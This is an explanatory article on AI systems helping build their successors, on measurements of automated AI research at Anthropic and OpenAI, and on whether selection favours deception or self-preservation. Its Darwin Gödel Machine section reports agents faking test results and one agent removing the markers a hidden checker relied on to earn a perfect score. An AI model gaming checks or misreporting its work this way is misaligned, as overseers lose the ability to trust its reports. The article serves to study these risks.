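# AI systems that help build their successors, and whether selection among them favours harmful traits

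## What recursive self-improvement and selection mean

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve the design of AI systems, which then become better at improving the next ones. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. AI companies now give a growing share of it to their existing systems, which write code, run experiments and check results. A system's successor is a newer system that it helped to design, train or test.

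Selection is an idea from evolutionary biology. When things differ in ways that affect how many copies each one leaves, and the copies resemble their originals, the types that leave more copies become common, even if nobody intends it. Selection matters for recursive self-improvement because developers build on some models, drop others, and use what they keep in the next round. As AI systems take over more of the designing, the traits of later systems will depend partly on which earlier ones people kept, copied and supplied with computing power. Some authors expect this to favour deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of power, even if no developer wants any of them.

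### How developers make a new model

The AI systems that help build their successors are mostly large language models. A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. It writes by repeating this step, adding one fragment each time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

Developers begin by collecting text, code and images, removing duplicates and low-quality material, and deciding how much of each kind to include. An older model can sort this material by quality, rewrite it, or produce new material. Traits can then pass fairly directly from one model to the next, because a model that learns from text another model wrote can pick up some of that model's habits.

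In the first stage of training, pre-training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The procedure needs no older model, but someone has to write the software, keep it running across thousands of chips and find out what broke. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the same work normally takes two or three days.

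Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Older models can write the tasks and grade the attempts. Using them as graders is tempting for work such as essays, which can't be checked automatically the way a program can be checked with tests. The grader's mistakes then affect what the new model learns. If the grader gives high marks to confident nonsense, the new model learns to produce it. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

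Then the developer tests the model and decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's behaviour and risks, has chapters on data and training, use inside the company, safety, and dangerous capabilities. Older models can write test questions, act as users and judge the answers. Anthropic already uses a Claude model to judge whether other Claude models succeeded in their coding sessions.

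Use inside the company matters here because a developer's own staff often work with a model before the public does, so the model can be helping to build its successor before anyone outside has seen it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), before OpenAI widened internal use of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its coding tool, it evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

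The decision to release a model also affects how widely it is copied. A released model runs on many machines at once, and some of its output ends up on the web, where developers gather data for later models. A shelved model has far fewer copies and adds far less to that data.

### Three things that share a name

People use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three different arrangements, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

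The mildest form of recursive self-improvement is AI assistance to human researchers. Harris (2026) uses the term this broadly in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, where it includes the part that AI systems already play in designing the next generation. People may still do a great deal of the work. In one Anthropic project, agents (models that act through tools over many steps) studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed the hypotheses, ran the tests and shared their findings with one another. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic concedes that the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

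A program can also improve its own scaffold, the code around a language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. For example, a coding agent that often submits failing work might edit its instructions so that it always runs the tests first, and keep the edit if its score goes up. The new version may also be better at making the next edit, which makes the process recursive. But the underlying model's weights don't change, and the agent still relies on them for everything it does.

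In the strict sense, recursive self-improvement means an AI builds its successor with no human needed at any stage. The AI chooses the research, prepares the data, runs the training, tests the result and starts again. Anthropic uses the term only in this sense. It says "We are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. It also says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

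Company ratings do not correspond exactly to these senses. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "AI Self-Improvement", and Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the "High" level in that category. Infobae describes the category as the ability to contribute to improving AI systems, which a model can have to a large degree while people still run the cycle.

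### Good's argument

The idea is much older than today's AI systems. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists a 1951 remark by Alan Turing that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and a first version of the self-improvement argument by the statistician I. J. Good in 1959. The source usually cited for the idea is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would never need to invent anything else.

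Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that if people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will be better than they are at designing machines. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to the machine it designs. Chalmers acknowledges two assumptions: that intelligence can be compared between systems, and that each machine does what it is capable of, which a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop.

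Good's argument concerns how capable the later machines would be, and he said little about their other traits. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones but declined to guess what principles they would use. The good outcome he described depended on a machine docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The argument from selection is one attempt to answer whether such a machine would be docile.

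### Lewontin's conditions

The biologist's account of how traits spread turns out to need very little biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject (he goes on to propose reformulations of his own):

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
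2. Differences in fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Inheritance: parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

While these conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin doesn't require living material or a particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through genes or culture. He doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with different division times undergo selection even in more broth than they can use, because the faster one makes up a growing share of the total.

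One of his examples is RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information but is not alive. Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a tube with raw materials and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants, and under some conditions the mutants replicated faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows replication. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, compared with 4.1 minutes for ordinary RNA. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the resistance gave no advantage.

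AI systems can meet the same conditions. Developers train many versions of a model that behave differently, then develop some further and abandon the rest. Traits pass on through weights, when training resumes from an existing model, and also through training data, code and design choices. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks uses Lewontin's conditions to argue that competition will favour selfish AIs. However, Lewontin himself found plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism, but almost no direct verification. It is easy to show that AI systems can undergo selection, but finding out how strongly they do, and for which traits, requires measurement.

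### Fitness is not usefulness

In the evolutionary sense, a system's fitness is how many descendants or copies it leaves, or how many resources its descendants receive, regardless of whether the system is good. Harris defines an AI program's fitness as the amount of computing resources that people choose to give its descendants. He treats the benefit to people, which he calls utility, separately. People might allocate the resources based on how well a program does a well-defined job, or on their own judgement after talking to it and testing what it designs.

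The two quantities will often move together, since people mostly keep what serves them, but they can also diverge. An AI that reports its failures candidly may lose resources to one that hides them, if the people in charge see only the reports. Cancer is a biological parallel, which Lewontin counts as natural selection among cells. Tumour cells are very fit as cells because they divide faster than their neighbours and crowd them out, but they may kill the body they live in. Lewontin describes radiation and chemotherapy as changes to the environment that lower the fitness of dividing cells.

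### A variant that starts at 1%

A small advantage can have a large effect over many generations. Suppose 1% of a population carries some trait, and carriers leave 10% more copies per generation than the rest. A type's new share equals its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness of the population. This is also the selection step in Harris's equations. If ordinary members have a fitness of 1 and carriers 1.1, the average is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.001, and the carriers' share rises from 1% to about 1.1% after one generation.

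Hardly anyone would notice, but the advantage compounds. After 50 generations the carriers' weight is 0.01 × 1.1^50, or about 1.17, against 0.99 for everyone else, so their share is 1.17 ÷ (1.17 + 0.99), or about 54%. The share is only 6% after 20 generations and 15% after 30, but it is above 99% after 100. With an advantage of 1% per generation instead of 10%, the carriers need about 460 generations to reach half. At the growth rates above, Spiegelman's resistant RNA would go from 1% to half in roughly 26 minutes.

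The example assumes that the advantage stays constant, but an advantage can easily disappear, as the RNA's does when the chemical is removed. The example also assumes faithful copying. If more than one in eleven of the carriers' offspring lost the trait, and nothing restored it, the losses would outweigh the 10% advantage and the trait would never spread. This matters for AI because Harris expects that advanced systems may design descendants with little in common with their parents after a single generation. Finally, the example assumes that nobody intervenes. A developer who can recognise the trait can delete every system that carries it while it is still at 6%.

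How long 50 generations take depends on what counts as a generation. They take more than twelve years if a generation is a major model release and a company makes four a year, but less than two months if it is a change to a scaffold that a program tests overnight.

This arithmetic does not involve goals, unlike the better-known argument from instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself, because a system that no longer runs cannot pursue its goal. In the selection argument, if AIs that happen to resist replacement leave more copies, for whatever reason, resistance becomes common even if no system reasons about preserving itself.

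How strongly the argument applies to real systems depends on how much of the work of building their successors AI systems do without people, and on which traits that process would select for.

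## How much of the work of building new AI is done by AI

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In August, Anthropic rated Claude as having "led" 26% of its AI research and development (AI R&D), which covers all the work of producing new AI systems. In October, outside researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A reader who saw only one of these figures might conclude that AI does nearly all the work, or only a quarter of it.

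Estimates of how much AI contributes to building new AI differ because they measure different quantities. The share of code written by AI leaves out research work other than coding, and it gives a thousand routine lines more weight than ten that contain a new idea. The share of tasks done by AI covers more of the work, but it depends on how someone divides the work into tasks and how much human help they allow when crediting a task to the AI. The speed of progress, meaning how quickly finished models improve, can lag far behind both shares if the remaining human work or a shortage of chips holds everything else up. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI assistance, such as a bigger budget for computing power.

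The share of tasks done by AI, particularly tasks that involve decisions, matters most for the selection argument because it affects how much influence today's systems have over the traits of later ones. Speed matters too, since faster progress leaves people less time to notice a trait that is spreading.

*When AI Builds AI*, the report on a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines the automation of AI R&D broadly, as any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field. It notes that some observers see AI's growing role in the work as evidence that fully automated research is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Most of the figures published since then come from AI companies, which hold the data but also have a commercial interest in looking advanced.

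### Writing code

AI does more of the coding than of any other part of the work, and coding is also the easiest part to measure. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase). Anthropic has since put the share at more than 80%, counting the lines merged into production software that it can trace to Claude. People probably type less than the remaining share, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other programs generated some of the rest automatically. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher figure, 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

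The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because line counts measure the quantity of code and are a poor measure of its quality.

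Staff estimates are lower. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the real effect was somewhat smaller. Many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and earlier research by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that software developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

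By October, employees were giving more extreme answers. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they estimated that the newest internal model sped them up about 12 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

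Anthropic sorts its coding sessions by difficulty and has a Claude model judge them, counting a session as a success only if the agent clearly did the task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This evidence is somewhat weakened because the judge and the agent belong to the same family of models and may miss the same errors. But Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier, which doesn't depend on the model's judgments. Staff don't fully agree on whether other engineers can understand the code and build on it, but many think that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

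Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to such a slow and tedious job, so the estimate doesn't measure time saved. Counts of code and fixes include this kind of work in full, even when it does little to speed up development of the next model.

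Claude now also reviews code at Anthropic, checking each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the company merges it. When Anthropic ran this automated reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website. Human review has become a bottleneck because people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. This puts pressure on the company to rely more on the automated reviewer, and so to let one Claude model approve code that another wrote.

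### Running experiments

An AI research experiment usually involves changing how a model learns, training a model with the change, and measuring whether it got better. Anthropic gives every new Claude model a miniature version of this cycle. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

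The number 52 means little by itself, since it depends on how much the starting code could be improved. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative, because they were all given the same task under the same rules. But the task suits a machine unusually well, because someone else has set the goal and timing the code shows whether each attempt improved it.

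CORE-Bench, a public test, measures whether AI systems can reproduce published research. Each system gets the code and data behind a paper and must rerun everything and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Researchers need this skill before they do original work, but a system can have it without being able to come up with its own ideas.

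OpenAI made a broader claim in September 2026, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that handles clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system doesn't have to choose its own tasks. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it also intends to keep under human supervision.

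Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the human total.

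eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly treats this number as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace. An hour of an agent's work counts the same whether the agent solves the problem or pursues an approach that fails, so the number shouldn't be read as three artificial researchers for every human one.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter was highest in August 2026, in records going back to January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of the company's coding agent, Codex, but available computing power also grew a good deal, and the two causes can't be separated using these figures.

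Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. This evidence may be more convincing than polls, because the researchers who stopped attending weren't trying to demonstrate a productivity gain. However, it covers only troubleshooting.

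OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded in sessions from January to July, and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose, but over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and if many of those were failures, the true success rates are lower than the published ones.

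The interventions are consistent with the announcement, since OpenAI defines an intern as working under direction. A researcher can often hand over a day's task, but has to monitor it and step in when it goes wrong.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is meant to cover all of the company's AI R&D in one measurement. Its scale, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it without human involvement. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

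Suppose a training run is slower than it should be. At AL3, an engineer asks Claude to measure where the time goes, looks at the results, asks it to rewrite one part, and decides what to try next. At AL4, the engineer tells Claude to find out why the run is slow and fix it, then checks on the work. At AL5, Claude would notice the problem itself, decide it was worth solving, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

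Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at the "leads" level on 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does a large part of the work under close direction. About two-thirds was therefore at AL3 itself. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude operated fully autonomously.

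So the word "leads" suggests more independence than the definition requires. The person still chooses the task and remains responsible for it, and most people would say that the person leads. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports the same result, and its headline makes Claude sound even more independent.

Anthropic's method is another reason for caution about the figure. Its own models made the ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Written records may also miss some of what people contribute. If two researchers decide over lunch to drop a project, the decision may leave hardly any trace, while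 an agent's work on the project leaves thousands of lines.

The steepness of the rise is also hard to interpret because the scale has only six levels, so a task that needs slightly less direction than before can move from "collaborates" to "leads". If many tasks were already near that boundary in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have moved many of them across it at about the same time. The index could then have risen from 1% to 26% without a comparable change in how the work gets done. Anthropic plans to publish the measurement regularly, which should help show whether that happened.

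The supervision in the definition of AL4 also has to be understood broadly. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. People can't watch that many agents step by step, so a monitoring program checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions the company analysed, or over 21,000 in total. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. An engineer may supervise the result of a task closely and still see very little of how the agents produced it.

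### From more output to faster progress

Eight times as much code may bring far less than eight times as much progress. The parts of the work that haven't sped up limit the overall pace, which is known in computing as Amdahl's law, and code review is already one such limit at Anthropic. Anthropic describes the same problem outside engineering, where its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Faster coding may also do little to shorten other steps in building a model, such as large training runs.

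The best outside estimate of how much faster an AI company is moving comes from METR. Its researchers worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 people and examined employee surveys, data on computing power and staffing, and results for released and unreleased models.

METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After accounting for other uncertainties, METR estimated a speed-up of roughly 2 times for well-defined tasks, and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

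METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and with it moves at about 2 times.

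The estimate is rather fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Infobae adds two of METR's own reservations. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look faster by comparison. The index also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement at messier work.

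METR's figure is higher than the estimates in Anthropic's reports on two of its recent models, at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5, because it includes newer models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks these unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, though he concedes that one could still argue this from the released models alone. He also notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

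Other researchers can't check the result properly. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for a number that METR itself considers very uncertain.

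The number also matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which include an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold by mid-July, though METR agrees with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### The work that people still do

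Both companies say that people decide what is worth doing and AI does more and more of the rest. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes to research there mainly as an assistant and seldom fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI on its own can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

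OpenAI has tried to measure this division by sorting the text its coding agents produced by research activity. It used a list of activities, also from Epoch AI, that has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August 2026 than in January. Writing code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have since grown noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' output.

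This is weaker evidence than it looks, because planning takes few words. A researcher might ask an agent which of five experiments to run, read a two-sentence answer and follow it. The agent would have made an important choice, but its answer would be a tiny share of the text counted, because the code for the experiment is so much longer.

Anthropic tested research judgement more directly. It searched sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had pursued a direction that turned out badly before the work got back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in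 April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

The comparison was biased against the researchers, because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when they chose poorly. On a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Together, the results suggest that Claude can often correct a researcher's mistake but would seldom improve on a good decision. In practice, researchers don't know in advance whether their next move is a good one, so a researcher who always took Claude's advice would discard many good decisions along with the bad ones. The test also covered only small steps within an investigation that someone had already chosen to begin.

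In an Anthropic project, AI agents researched how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing, although the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, and by Anthropic's account people contributed little apart from the direction. That direction included the scoring rules, which gave the agents a fixed measure to improve. Much research has no such measure, and choosing one is part of the judgement the project left to people.

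People disagree about how much progress is limited by the need for humans to choose research problems. One could argue that choosing the right problem matters most in research, and that a system that can't do this is only a capable assistant. Anthropic replies that great new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems, each researcher can direct far more work with its help. The company also suspects that research judgement is another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% is consistent with that view, but it is weak evidence because it covers only two models and one kind of decision.

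There is therefore fairly good evidence that people still choose the large research directions. Most of it comes from the companies, but it goes against their interest in appearing advanced, and it agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR. There is much less evidence about how independent those choices are. When a manager decides which of two models to develop further, the decision may depend on tests that an older model wrote and graded, and on a summary of the results that it also drafted. A measurement that records only who made the final decision would count this as human work, even though the older model had a good deal of influence over the choice.

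## Programs that rewrite themselves and keep the best versions

Selection among AI systems is easiest to observe in research systems where a program produces variants of an agent, scores them, uses a few lines of code to choose which ones to build on, and records every step. AI companies decide which models to develop further through meetings, test results and budgets, and outsiders see little of that process. However, the research systems usually change only the scaffold from one generation to the next, not the model.

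The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

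### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM starts with a single coding agent in its archive. The agent can run commands and edit files, but its editing tool can only overwrite whole files. The DGM then makes 80 attempts to produce new agents, starting each attempt by choosing a parent from the archive.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. Its selection weight is 1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))), divided by one plus the number of offspring. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. After nine offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, and the weaker agent is almost as likely to be chosen if it still has none.

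In most cases, OpenAI's o1 model then reads the log of a task the parent failed, along with the hidden tests the parent's solution had to pass, and proposes one improvement. o1 is instructed to suggest something that would help with coding in general, not a fix for that task. The parent receives the proposal as a feature request and implements it in its own code. One parent replaced its whole-file editing tool with one that swaps a single piece of text, provided the text occurs exactly once in the file. Many later agents descended from the modified version.

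The new agent then takes a coding test, either SWE-bench, which consists of reported problems in real software projects, or Polyglot, which consists of programming exercises in several languages. Each agent tries 10 tasks first, and agents that do well enough go on to a larger set.

The DGM keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent. It is only less likely to use a low-scoring agent as a parent. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score, so a system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that lineage.

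### What the comparison runs show

The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores below come from a smaller set of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
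| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) makes the least progress when its archive of earlier agents is removed. Each new working agent then replaces the last regardless of its score, so there is no selection for performance and the system hardly improves. Self-modification appears to matter too, since the system does worse when the first agent does all the editing. However, the comparison rests on a single run of each version, and a full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. On the cheaper Polyglot test, three runs of the full DGM gave similar results.

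In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) reanalysed the DGM's public records. The results suggest that the DGM's improvement came more from selection, and less from intelligent editing, than one might assume. The DGM picks at random which failed task to show the diagnosing model, so if the diagnosis guides the edit, the new agent should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed. Across 145 modifications, new agents solved the task shown 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failures 11.6% of the time. With this much data, the study would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points.

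Edits that helped with every task equally would give the same result, so it doesn't show that the edits were useless. But the average edit in the main SWE-bench run raised the score by only about one point. A typical edit repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. He then simulated the run with edits whose average effect was exactly zero, keeping the DGM's rules for choosing parents. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Some edits help by chance, the system builds on those more often, and the best score rises. The simulation shows that selection would have been enough to produce the rise, but it doesn't rule out other contributing factors.

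It also offers a different explanation for the advantage of self-modification. Agents that edited themselves broke their own code less often, although better agents didn't make better edits. On SWE-bench, 49% of their attempts produced a working agent, against 33% when the first agent made every edit, so there were more agents to select from.

The DGM never changes its language models' weights, its tests, the number of attempts, or its rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. Boudry cites the fixed tests in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* to reject the suggestion that the DGM is edging towards uncontrolled evolution.

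### An agent that defeated its own check

The DGM also produced a clear case of reward hacking. During long tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the SWE-bench agents, sometimes wrote out a command and its result without running anything. In one example it listed six tests as passed, though none had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such a log becomes part of the text the model works from, so the agent later proceeded as if its code had passed.

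Zhang and colleagues tried to use the DGM to remove this fault. They tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks and scored it from 0 to 2. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding faked tool use in its logs. If it had none, it could earn up to one more for using real tools throughout. To detect fakes, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

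Over 150 iterations, the DGM found two promising agents. One scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Its lineage first improved the logging of tool use, then tried remedies such as deleting tool results from the model's text when no tool had run. The other scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers that the checker looked for and recorded tool use in a different format. The checker therefore reported that the agent no longer faked anything, although the underlying fault remained.

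The researchers noticed because the DGM stores every change to an agent's code, including the one that removed the markers. The edit was short, and a comment in the new code described it as using a "structured format instead of text markers", as a programmer might describe routine tidying. The edit broke an explicit instruction, but nothing in it shows that the model was trying to defeat the check. Either way, this agent scored higher than the one that had made real progress.

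The case is good evidence that an automatic search can find a way around its own test and rank the result first, even when the test is hidden. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues say such hacking was more frequent when agents could see the checking code, but they give no counts. They also don't report that the change spread to later agents. The DGM's usual rules don't let an agent with a perfect score become a parent, so we can learn little from this case about whether cheating would take over a population.

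The set-up also made cheating unusually easy, because the agent could edit the code that wrote the markers the check relied on. In the main experiments, hidden tests determined whether each task was solved. The researchers reviewed the logs and changes from those runs and found no sign of agents hard-coding answers to particular tests.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, also evolves code, but it searches for better programs to solve a user's problem rather than rewriting itself. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as the system's fitness function and the language model as the source of mutations, which the model produces by altering some of the better programs found so far.

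AlphaEvolve is stricter than the DGM about what it keeps. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into the database. To keep the population diverse, the system can evolve several groups separately or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

One problem Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve was to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses to write code. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large matrix multiplications, the arithmetic that takes up much of a training run. Google DeepMind reported that this made an important routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

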